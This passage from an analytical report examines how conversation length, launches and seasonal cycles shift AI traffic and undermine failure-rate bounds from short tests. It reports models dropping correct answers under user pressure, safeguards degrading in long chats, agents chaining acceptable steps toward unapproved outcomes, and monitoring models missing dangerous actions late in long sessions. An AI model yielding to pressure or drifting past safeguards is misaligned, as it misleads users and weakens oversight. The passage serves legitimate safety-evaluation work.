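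The average can also rise while most requests stay short. If 90 of 100 requests have 500 tokens and the other ten have 10,500, the average is 1,500. If those ten grow to 55,500 tokens each, the average rises to 6,000, but the median stays at 500. Aubakirova and colleagues write that the median request is no longer a simple question, but they report only average lengths, which can't establish that.

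### Agent sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives separate figures for typical and extreme use of Claude Code. It measures how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, a stretch Anthropic calls a turn.

| Length of a Claude Code turn | Autumn 2025 | Early January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
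| 99.9th percentile | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |

The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. Only the longest turns grew much, and by the end one turn in a thousand lasted at least 60 times as long as the median.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the distribution, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. It also suggests that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Growth in turn length can therefore reverse, so a developer shouldn't extrapolate from three months of it.

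The earlier increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that better models weren't the only cause, and that users had also come to trust the agent with more ambitious work. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users, so they hadn't stopped supervising. But they were more likely to step in after an action than before it, which is too late to prevent a failure such as a deleted database.

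Time is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does. A faster model can take more actions in the same 45 minutes, and an agent that divides its work among several copies of itself can finish sooner.

Counting human messages can be even more misleading. In June 2026, Anthropic compared how people produce blog posts and articles in different products. The median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. After that prompt, the agent may still take many steps, reading files and writing and revising drafts without further human input.

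Length also depends on the task. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those that produced an app used more than three times the median number of tokens, while those that produced an explanation typically used about a fifth of the median. When users shift towards building software, the developer has to correct for the change in length as well as the change in subject.

### From risk per turn to risk per conversation

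From here on, a turn means one user message and the model's reply. Let h be the probability that the model fails on a turn, given that it hasn't failed earlier in the conversation. If h is the same on every turn, the model gets through k turns without failing with probability (1 − h)^k, so

risk per conversation = 1 − (1 − h)^k

| Turns | Risk per conversation if h = 0.01% | Risk per conversation if h = 0.1% |
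|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 13 | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39% |

If a model fails on a small fraction h of turns, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation of k turns is about h multiplied by k, as long as that product is small. A developer whose model fails on 0.01% of turns can therefore claim a failure rate below 0.1% for conversations of up to about ten turns, but not for longer ones. For an agent session, k should be the number of steps the agent takes, since a single human prompt may set off hundreds.

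The longest conversations can produce a large share of failures. Suppose that every conversation has five turns and h is 0.01%, so that 0.05% of conversations contain a failure. If one conversation in 100 then grows to 500 turns, the share with a failure nearly doubles, to 0.098%, and the long conversations make up half of those with a failure. A developer who tracked only the median length would see no change, because it is still five turns. Average length is a better guide when the risk per turn is constant.

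The formula does not hold if the risk varies by conversation. Suppose the model fails on 1% of turns in one conversation out of 100 and never fails in the rest. A test of opening prompts would measure a failure rate of 0.01%, but about 0.4% of 50-turn conversations would contain a failure. At 500 turns the figure could not exceed 1%, far below the 4.9% in the table. Across all conversations, h would fall with each turn because the risky conversations would already have failed.

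The risk per turn can also rise as a conversation gets longer. If h is 0.01% for the first ten turns and 0.1% afterwards, about 4% of 50-turn conversations will contain a failure, eight times as many as under constant risk. Testing only opening prompts cannot distinguish these cases, however many prompts are tested.

### Does the risk per turn stay constant?

In August 2025, OpenAI said that parts of its model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but eventually give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI gave no rate, so a developer can't use the statement to calculate a bound, but the admission is against the company's own interest and concerns a kind of failure that safety tests should measure.

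Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measured risk by turn using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. They put 700 questions from 39 subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then sent up to eight follow-up messages pressing the model to change its answer. Some asked "Are you sure?", while others insulted the model, claimed expertise or pretended it had already agreed to a wrong answer. They counted a conversation as failed when the model first gave an incorrect answer.

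In the researchers' held-out test data, 88 of 140 conversations failed within the eight rounds. A constant risk of about 12% per round would produce the same total, but the failures would then have come after 3.9 rounds on average, rather than the observed 5.7. The later timing means that the risk rose as the pressure continued, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion that it accelerates. Differences between conversations can't explain the later timing, since they would make failures come earlier.

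Li and colleagues also found that sudden changes between one user message and the next greatly increased the risk of failure, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, while gradual change that accumulated over the conversation appeared to reduce it. The second finding is weaker because a conversation that fails in round two has had little time to accumulate change, so a high total may be a result of surviving longer rather than a cause of it. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

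The study stops at eight rounds and measures wrong answers under deliberate pressure. Most users don't spend eight messages disputing a correct answer, and a failure risk of 12% per round is more than a thousand times the 0.01% in the earlier examples. The study is good evidence that risk can depend on the turn, but it doesn't measure how quickly a rare safety failure becomes more common as a conversation continues.

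In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's behaviour can stop drifting as a conversation continues. At each turn, they gave a small open model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation so far and compared the probabilities each assigned to possible next tokens. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If the small model had gradually stopped following its instructions, the divergence should have kept rising.

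They ran two kinds of test:

- **Rewriting under pressure:** The model had to produce exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user asked for conflicting changes, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote.
- **Simulated customers:** The model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as booking a flight or exchanging a product, in conversations of about ten turns.

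In both tests, divergence fluctuated around a level instead of climbing steadily. When the researchers reminded the simulated customers of their goal at turns four and seven, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. In the rewriting test, however, the estimated long-run divergence for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force pulls the model back whenever it strays. They base this on a regression in which higher divergence on one turn predicts a fall on the next. But random noise around a fixed level would produce the same pattern, with a slope of −1, and most of their slopes are close to that. The regression therefore supports the finding that divergence didn't climb, but it doesn't show that anything corrected it.

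Their result doesn't contradict that of Li and colleagues, because divergence from GPT-4.1 isn't a failure rate. A model can be safe even if it phrases everything differently from GPT-4.1, and a model that matches GPT-4.1 closely can make the same dangerous mistake. Even if failure risk followed divergence and leveled off, the risk per turn would only be constant, so a 50-turn conversation would still be about ten times as likely to contain a failure as a five-turn one.

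Spreading a task over several messages can also cause failures. UNIAN's *Чат-боти ШІ тупішають після тривалого спілкування з людьми*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a Microsoft Research and Salesforce study of more than 200,000 conversations with models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time when they received a task in a single request, but only about 65% when the user supplied it over several turns, so the failure rate at least tripled. A developer who condensed real conversations into single test prompts would have missed most of these failures.

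### Results from 2026

Newer models seem to do better in long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports results from OpenAI's own tests on extended simulated conversations about self-harm, in which newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The article gives no comparison with short conversations, so it doesn't show whether length still affects how often the models break the policies.

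With a 1% failure rate per response, about 18% of conversations with 20 responses would contain at least one failure if the risk were constant. For the earlier model, the share would be 95%. The actual shares are probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same difficult conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results for cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. After an update, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also chose difficult cases, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary traffic.

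The same update addressed warning signs spread across separate conversations. A request may look harmless unless the model knows what the user wrote the day before, so OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes that carry over for a limited time. Testing complete conversations one at a time is not enough to catch this kind of failure, so the developer would have to test a user's whole recent history.

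The formula may also fail for agents, because it multiplies a risk per step and there may be no single step at which an agent failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each of an agent's actions may look acceptable even though the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI's evaluations of a long-running model were designed for shorter tasks and missed failures that appeared during limited internal use. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions helped them stay within those instructions for longer.

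OpenAI concluded that a test should reflect the "distribution and horizon length" of real sessions, which applies the same-distribution assumption to session length. OpenAI's evidence comes from one internal model and includes no failure rates, but the failures occurred in actual use, whereas most of the other studies used scripted or simulated users.

Long sessions are also harder to label. According to Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, researchers at Anthropic found in May 2026 that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when they came near the end of a long interaction. A developer who uses a model to review transcripts could therefore undercount failures in the longest sessions. If sessions grew longer, the measured failure rate might stay flat or fall while the true rate rose.

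### What a test of short prompts can support

A bound from opening prompts covers only first replies. The same test can still reveal that long conversations are unsafe, because a failure in the first reply counts however the conversation continues. If the model fails on 2% of opening prompts, at least 2% of conversations with such openings will contain a failure. A test that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit on that share, because later replies can fail too.

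Running more short tests still leaves a developer assuming that risk is constant across turns. Under that assumption, a 0.1% bound for 50-turn conversations requires a bound of 0.002% per turn, which takes about 150,000 single prompts without a failure. Testing 3,000 complete 50-turn conversations and finding no failures supports the same bound without that assumption. This also takes 150,000 replies, but it requires far more computation because the model has to process the earlier messages again.

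The main difficulty in testing long conversations is supplying the user's messages, since what people write next depends on how the model answered. Williams and colleagues avoided this by having a candidate model write only the next reply in a logged conversation. A developer could cut logged conversations at turns 5, 20 and 50, test the next reply at each point, and see whether the risk rises. The earlier replies would come from another model, so the test would miss failures that build up from the candidate's own mistakes.

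The test also needs enough long sessions. A random sample of 3,000 Claude Code turns would include about three from the longest 0.1%. Even if none of the three failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for turns of that length would be 63%. Developers can oversample long sessions and then weight the results by how common each length is in current traffic, as they would for a small task category. For example, if sessions of more than 50 turns grow from 0.5% to 2% of traffic, their results need four times as much weight.

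Such weighting requires the developer to know where each session begins and ends. Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code but cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. For agents that customers build, the company could state a bound per request, but it could state one per session only with the customers' records.

The longest Claude Code turns grew without jumps at model releases, which is evidence against the per-model view. This evidence supports the trigger view only if the developer tracks the longest sessions as well as typical ones.

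## Abrupt shifts after new capabilities and features

The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly through several model releases, but other parts of traffic have changed abruptly. If these shifts happen because new capabilities attract new uses, a developer can schedule renewals of its failure-rate bound around its own launches. That schedule won't work if the shifts come from a free offer, a rival's release or one large customer.

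### Launches in 2025

Image generation produced the clearest jump on ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, and multimedia's share of messages spiked in April, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, a summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues. Much of the increase lasted, with the share rising from 2% in mid-2024 to 7.8% in mid-2026. OpenAI also released its o3 model that April, which could have attracted some requests to analyse images.

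Some very rare tasks became much more common on Claude after Anthropic added tools for them. In 2025, Anthropic compared two samples of conversations and found that searching electronic sources and databases had grown from 0.03% to 0.49% of the total, a 16-fold increase. Internet-based research had grown 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%. Anthropic had released web search in March and a Research mode in April, and it thinks web search probably caused the growth in searching.

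A random sample of 3,000 conversations from before these launches would have had about a 9% chance of including an internet research task. After the launches, those tasks alone could have pushed the overall failure rate above a 0.1% bound if the model had failed on more than 37% of them.

Similar growth can occur without a matching launch. Between the same two samples, the share of conversations about developing instructional materials rose from 0.2% to 1.5%, a larger gain in percentage points than for either of the launch-linked tasks. Anthropic suggests this happened because more educators had started using Claude.

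Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, spread more gradually. OpenAI released the full version of o1, the first widely adopted one, in December 2024. On OpenRouter, reasoning models' share of tokens rose from negligible in early 2025 to more than half by November, an increase that Aubakirova and colleagues describe as steady.

The measure also counts every token sent to a model that can reason, whatever the user asked. When a company replaces its standard model with a reasoning model, customers who upgrade add to the total even if their prompts stay the same. The rise is therefore good evidence that people switched models, but only weak evidence of a change in what they ask for.

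Releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, coincided with traffic spikes on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues cite DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 as examples, and report that the gains continued beyond the release weeks, which they take as a sign of real production use. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens.

That lasting gain belonged to open-weight models as a group. Two DeepSeek models together accounted for over half of open-weight tokens early in the data, but by late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter. MiniMax's models went from nothing to substantial traffic in three months. Some users also leave and return. In one group of DeepSeek R1 users, the share still active fell at first, then rose around the third month. A bound for one of these models could therefore need renewal several times a year, even while overall demand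 for open-weight models held steady.

### Agents as a new way to use the same model

The growth of Claude Code and Cowork is harder to tie to a date. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report that most Claude use had been conversational a year earlier, and that the rapid growth of these two products had since shifted use towards long-running tasks. The number of Claude Code users doubled in early 2026 alone.

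Anthropic rated from 1 to 5 how much freedom people gave Claude to make decisions. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kind of task, and the rest came from differences in what they asked Claude to produce.

Among sessions that used a Sonnet model, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the choice of model doesn't explain all of it. A new product can apparently change how people use an unchanged model. But Anthropic compared the products at one time and didn't follow people as they moved from chat to Claude Code, so the gap may exist because people who like to delegate chose Claude Code.

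Opus handles 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. If Claude Code grows faster than chat, agent sessions will make up a growing share of Opus traffic, and a bound based on the old mix will underweight them.

OpenAI's Codex also grew quickly, with weekly users increasing more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task. The monthly share of individual users who sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

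People who send more requests are more likely to send at least one big task, even if their typical request stays the same. If the chance of a request being that large had not changed, users would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to produce the whole rise. Heavier use may explain part of the increase, but people probably also started delegating larger tasks.

### Two launches in 2026

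Traffic shifted quickly to DeepSeek when it launched V4. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from applications to AI companies' models. DeepSeek's share of the service's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, when it also handled 49% of tokens from coding agents. The figures end with the launch month, so they don't show whether the gain lasted.

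Total traffic on the service grew by 20% that month, so we can estimate whether DeepSeek took work from others. The last column below sets the April total at 100.

| Company | Share in April | Share in May | Volume in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Under 1% | 17% | 20 |
| Anthropic | 26% | 32% | 38 |
| OpenAI | About 13% | About 13% | 16 |
| All others | About 60% | About 38% | 46 |

Total traffic to companies other than DeepSeek barely changed, but the companies in the last row together lost about a quarter of theirs. Among coding agents, xAI and MiniMax lost much of their share. These companies could have had a different task mix in May without changing their models, tools or prices.

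Claude Fable 5 provides better evidence on whether a more capable model attracts new uses. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, but three days later a US export control directive cut off access for all customers until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. Claude Code can record in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) which model it used, so Hua could track the developers' choice of model on the code-sharing site GitHub.

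Fable 5 accounted for 82.3% of these developers' pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned. The first figure is high partly because Hua selected developers who had used the model before the suspension. During the suspension, Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6% of their pull requests, so an older, unchanged model gained these users almost overnight.

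The kind of work hardly changed when Fable 5 became unavailable or when it returned, although Fable 5 scored 10.8 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The share of pull requests in the developers' own projects stayed between 69% and 72%. Hua also studied upgrades to other Claude models and found no sign that people gave the new models harder tasks. Descriptions of the changes didn't get longer, and new features didn't become a larger share of the work. However, the share of pull requests in the developers' own projects rose from 64.3% to 74.5% after those upgrades.

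Hua's results are evidence against the claim that every gain in capability brings new uses, but they cover only a few weeks of public coding work, and people might need months to think of new uses. A better coding model is also a smaller change for users than an image generator, which lets them ask for something the product couldn't make before, or made badly.

### Jumps without a new capability

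xAI's traffic on OpenRouter changed after a free offer. Programming had often made up more than 80% of its tokens, but in late November 2025 the shares of technology, roleplay and academic work grew noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues link the change to consumer applications that had started to offer an xAI model for free, which probably brought in many people who weren't developers. Their data end that month, so they can't show whether these users stayed.

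Price can also slow a move to a new model. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 at a higher price than its predecessor. At the end of that month, it had only 7% of the Flash family's tokens on Vercel's service, while the older model had 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, launched in February, reached 30% of its own family's tokens almost immediately and led the family by the next month. Vercel attributes the slower move to price, though the two launches also involved different kinds of models suited to different customers.

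Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price goes with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That estimate compares different models at one time rather than following one model through a price cut. It can't predict the effect of making a model free, which may attract people who would never have opened a paid account.

A single customer can cause a spike too. In the web version of their study, Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of a jump in tool use in May 2025 to "one sizable account" that briefly raised total volume. They don't give the account's size, but suppose that tool calls make up 10% of a platform's tokens and a new customer adds 5% to total volume, all of it tool calls. The share of tool calls rises to about 14% and falls back when the customer leaves. A test sample drawn during the spike would give tool calls too much weight for the rest of the year.

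An employer can have a similar effect by changing how its staff work. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of the tokens staff generated rose from almost zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, then to roughly 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues note that the company was promoting Codex internally at the time with training sessions and regular feedback. Better tools may have helped, but a model developer couldn't predict a shift caused by a customer's training programme from its own launch schedule.

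Users can also switch models for the same task. In May 2025, proprietary models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens on OpenRouter. By late 2025, their share had fallen to 42%, while the share of open-weight models from outside China had risen from 22% to 43%. Roleplay remained the largest use of open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people prefer these models for roleplay because they often have fewer content filters and are easier to customise.

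These figures are shares of roleplay traffic, so proprietary models didn't necessarily receive less of it. If total roleplay traffic grew by two thirds, proprietary models received as much as before. Even then, the developer of an open-weight model would have had far more roleplay to test for, although overall demand on the platform might have looked steady.

The mix of topics for one company can change even more. Science fell from over half of the tokens sent to OpenAI's models on OpenRouter earlier in 2025 to under 15% late in the year, while programming and technology grew to 29% each. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as deeper use by developers. A few heavy accounts could produce a similar change in token shares, and the published averages can't rule that out.

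### How to attribute a jump to a launch

A developer should first check whether the category was already growing. Suppose coding rises from 20% to 26% of a service's traffic in the quarter after a launch. If it had already been rising by two points a quarter, that trend explains only two of the six points. The developer can then look at a similar service that launched nothing. If coding there had also been rising by two points a quarter but rose by three that quarter, something that affected both services probably caused one of the remaining four points. The launch may account for the other three.

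The comparison is misleading if the launch also affects the other service. If programmers leave that service for the new feature, its coding share falls and the comparison overstates the launch's effect. Other companies on Vercel's service are therefore a poor comparison for DeepSeek, which may have taken their customers.

The developer also needs to separate existing users from new ones, as Chatterji and colleagues did for ChatGPT. If existing users' coding share barely moved, the launch mostly brought in programmers, but if it rose as much as the overall coding share, existing users found a new use for the model. Recalculating the shares without the largest accounts would show whether one customer caused the jump.

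Hua made this kind of comparison for the share of pull requests that developers merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. In simplified form:

effect of Fable 5 = (its users' rate with access − their rate during the suspension) − (the control group's change over the same dates)

Hua averaged this over the periods before and after the suspension and found a rise of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. A difference between the groups could mimic an effect only if it appeared when access ended and disappeared when access returned. Neither group had Fable 5 in the weeks before the release or during the suspension, and Hua found no significant difference between those two periods. If the users who had to switch slowed Opus 4.8 down, the control group would have experienced the same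 delays because it was using the same model.

Adoption dates are weaker evidence than launch dates because users choose when to adopt. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that developers start using unfamiliar programming languages when they adopt Claude Code. Those who had worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience. But some developers may adopt Claude Code because they have already decided to learn a new language, so the paper describes the result as an association, not a settled causal effect.

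Even when researchers follow the same people, they need a long enough record from before the launch. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of practice habits among competitive programmers, groups people by whether they began competing before or after GitHub released its Copilot coding assistant in June 2021. It measures how each person's habits changed after a later launch, ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If it had measured changes from Copilot's release instead, the later group would have had almost no record from before the launch, and the study could not have separated the effects of AI from those of becoming a competitor.

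Most of the published cases fall short of this standard:

| Case | Evidence on timing | Comparison without the event | Same users before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image generation | Spike the month after launch | No | No |
| Claude web search and Research mode | Two samples | No | No |
| Open-weight releases on OpenRouter | Weekly shares | No | No |
| xAI's free offer | Weekly shares | No | No |
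| DeepSeek V4 | Monthly shares | No | No |
| Fable 5 suspension | Exact dates | Yes, for merge rates | Yes |

Only the Fable 5 study meets the whole standard, and only for merge rates. Its finding that the type of work stayed the same comes from following Fable 5's users. The image-generation case is still fairly convincing because the new requests closely match the new tool. The Codex data are less clear because OpenAI launched a macOS app and opened Codex to free and low-cost accounts at the same point on the growth chart, so a rise after that point could come from the app, the price or both.

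### Preparing for jumps

A developer who knows when a feature will launch can test the new use before anyone depends on it. Suppose a model fails on 0.05% of existing traffic, and the developer wants to keep claiming a failure rate below 0.1% after adding image generation. If the developer runs 300 independent image prompts and finds no failures, the failure rate for images could still be as high as 1%. That result supports the claim only while images make up less than about 5% of traffic, and multimedia on ChatGPT passed that level within months. If 3,000 image prompts produce no failures, the upper bound for images falls to 0.1%, which supports the claim at any share of traffic.

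It is hard to write test prompts for a feature that nobody has used yet. Testers may ask for landscapes and logos while the public uploads family photographs. A limited release would supply real prompts, and the developer could cap the feature's share of traffic until it had tested enough of them. The developer could also start with a limited release before making a free offer of its own, and cap that traffic in the same way.

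Other jumps may come without such notice. A reseller can give a model away, a customer can train its whole staff in a month, and a joke format can spread online in a day. Competitors don't usually tell each other their release dates. Anthropic received the Fable 5 directive late on a Friday afternoon, and the users Hua studied had stopped using the model within a day. A developer could ask large customers to tell it before they send a new kind of traffic, but it can measure many of these changes only after they begin.

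A developer on the per-model view would have renewed its bound when image generation and web search were added, if it counted new tools as a change to the model, but not when users arrived from another model. Not renewing might have done little harm in the Fable 5 case, because the new users brought the same kind of work. A developer on the calendar view could miss a brief spike between two renewals, or sample during a spike and mistake it for normal traffic.

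The image-generation and web-search cases support the trigger view for launches the developer controls, but the jumps caused by free offers, single customers and rival models favour the monitoring view.

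## Daily, weekly and seasonal cycles

Some jumps in traffic reverse and recur on a regular schedule. A developer who samples traffic at the wrong time can mistake such a cycle for lasting drift or leave a recurring peak out of the test.

### Hours and weekdays

Anthropic switched its Economic Index to daily samples in June 2026 and can now break usage down by the hour. In chat and Cowork, personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This is an increase by a factor of about 1.4 between Friday and Saturday, compared with only 1.2 on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026.

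At weekends, people ask less often for business emails, marketing copy and slide decks, and more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model fails in 0.14% of personal conversations and 0.01% of all others. Its overall failure rate would rise by about a third every weekend, from 0.056% to 0.074%, and fall back every Monday.

Tasks from higher-paid occupations also make up a larger share of work at weekends than on weekdays, even after Anthropic removes computing jobs from the analysis. In Claude Code, backend architecture and API debugging are among the tasks that lose the most share at weekends, while agent design, quantitative trading and gaming are among those that gain the most.

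Within a day, people ask for news at around 7 a.m. local time, and business correspondence peaks slightly at 10 to 11 a.m. Recipe requests reach 2.3 times their average frequency at 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m. Anthropic's hourly chart shows shares of conversations, so if few people use Claude at 5 a.m., a few sleepless users can produce that peak even if most sleep questions arrive at other hours.

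Microsoft found similar cycles on the consumer version of Copilot. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations, sampled at about 144,000 a day from 7 January to 25 September 2025. On desktop computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy climbed during the night. In August, programming was more common than games on weekdays but less common at weekends.

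The mix of topics depended on the device as much as on the hour. On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. The mix was also steadier on phones, where 11 combinations of topic and purpose appeared in the monthly top ten over the period, compared with 20 on desktop. A developer who tested mostly on desktop conversations would have given health questions too little weight all year.

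Costa-Gomes and colleagues publish ranks instead of shares, so a developer can't calculate growth factors from their results. If technology had 10.1% of conversations and work had 10.0%, a tiny change could swap their ranks. Health could double its share on phones and still be ranked first.

### Deadlines and other dated events

The sharpest peak in Anthropic's data came just before the US tax filing deadline of 15 April. On 14 April, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They were about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. May is a low baseline because most Americans have just filed, so the peak would probably be smaller relative to the full-year average.

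Copilot conversations about personal growth and wellness became more common in the days before Valentine's Day, and relationship questions spiked on the day itself.

Neither company's report measures the effect of an election or a disaster. Costa-Gomes and colleagues have a category for news and current events, but they mostly report its monthly rank, which could hide a surge lasting a day or two. An election would be easier to prepare for than an earthquake because its date is known, although many of the questions would depend on candidates and events that nobody could include in a test written a year earlier.

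### School terms

Coursework traffic has a large seasonal cycle. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer, about 40% of the peak. These messages also increase on Sunday evenings, before the school week starts. OpenAI doesn't give total American messages for those weeks, so these figures don't show how much coursework's share of traffic changes. On Copilot, language learning and science fell in rank during the summer while entertainment rose.

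According to Anthropic, winter breaks explain part of the fall in coursework on Claude.ai, from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. If existing users' coursework share stayed at 19%, new casual users could explain the whole drop only by sending at least 37% or so of February's conversations, even if none of those involved coursework. That is possible on a fast-growing service, but two short samples can't show whether it happened.

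School holidays are also a popular explanation for falls in total use. Business Insider's *School's out for summer* (2023) reported preliminary estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics firm, that worldwide visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7% from May to June 2023. Fortune (2023) attributed the fall to students no longer having homework. Similarweb's data on users' ages support that explanation better than the total does, because people aged 18 to 24 made up a smaller share of ChatGPT's users over the summer, particularly in the United States.

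The evidence from OpenRouter is much weaker. Futurism reported that average daily use of OpenAI's models there fell from 79.6 billion tokens in May 2025 to 36.7 billion in June, and linked the fall to the end of the school year. Giles (2025), in *ChatGPT use is picking up again*, linked the later recovery to the new term. But OpenRouter mainly carries requests from applications, so it would record little of what students type into ChatGPT itself. The fall is also implausibly large for an end-of-term effect, because even if all coursework requests had stopped, coursework would have had to account for more than half of the tokens in May.

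A few large customers are a more likely cause. The account that Aubakirova and colleagues blamed for a spike in May may have made June look low by comparison. TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools and classes resume* reports a rebound to 78.3 billion tokens on 18 September, and its headline partly attributes the rebound to one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Millions of students returning to school would probably have affected more than one model.

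A fall in total use doesn't by itself affect a bound on the failure rate per conversation. If every category shrinks by half, there are fewer failures per day, but the task mix and the overall failure rate stay the same. The bound may no longer hold if some categories shrink more than others, because that changes the task mix.

### Separating season from trend

A sample that covers a full week includes both weekdays and a weekend, but it still comes from only one season. A category's share of traffic in week t can be written as

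share = a + b × t + s(week of the year) + noise

where a is the starting level, b is the lasting change per week, and s is a seasonal effect that repeats every year. When a developer compares a week in November with a week in February, the difference contains about 13 weeks of trend plus the gap between the two seasonal effects, and no calculation on those two numbers can separate them.

The simplest remedy is to compare the same week in two different years, because the seasonal effect then cancels out. The coursework shares below are invented:

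| | November | February |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 13% |
| Second year | 18% | 11% |

Coursework's share of traffic falls by seven percentage points from the first November to the first February. Each month's share is only two points lower a year later, so the trend accounts for about half a point of the quarterly fall, and the other 6.5 points are seasonal. A developer who mistook the whole fall for a trend would expect coursework to disappear within the year.

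When comparing weeks a year apart, a gap of exactly 52 weeks keeps the weekdays aligned, whereas the same date, such as 14 April, falls on a different weekday the next year. Ramadan, Easter and Lunar New Year change dates from year to year, so the developer should match those weeks by event instead of date. Matching removes the seasonal effect, but the difference will still include the effect of any feature launched between the two weeks.

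Some published comparisons use the same time of year. Chatterji and colleagues compared June 2024 with June 2025 when they measured the rise in non-work messages on ChatGPT, so the season is unlikely to explain the rise. But OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* compares countries' rankings by messages per person between the first and second quarters of 2026. Schools in much of the southern hemisphere are on their long summer holiday for part of the first quarter, so a country there could climb the ranking because its students have gone back to class.

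With a longer record, a developer can estimate the trend and the season together by fitting a yearly wave:

share = a + b × t + c × sin(2πt/52) + d × cos(2πt/52) + noise

Software chooses the four numbers that bring the curve closest to the weekly data. The trend is b, while c and d set the height of the wave and the time of year when it peaks. A smooth wave suits gradual changes, such as those caused by the weather, but it would miss a two-day surge around a tax deadline. For deadlines and school holidays, the developer can add a term that equals 1 in the affected weeks and 0 in all others.

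Neither method works on a few months of data. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) tracked Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers, from 1 June to 22 September 2025. Requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of the total, which the paper interprets as a move from looking things up towards drafting and polishing text. The 114 days of data fit both a steady trend, which would take the share to about 22% by the following June, and a summer effect, which would return it to 38%.

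Few services have published enough data to do better:

| Data | Period | Times each calendar month appears |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI's Signals) | July 2024 to September 2026 | 2 or 3 |
| WildChat-4.8M | April 2023 to July 2025 | 2 or 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | January to September 2025 | 1 |
| M365 Copilot Chat | June to September 2025 | 1 |

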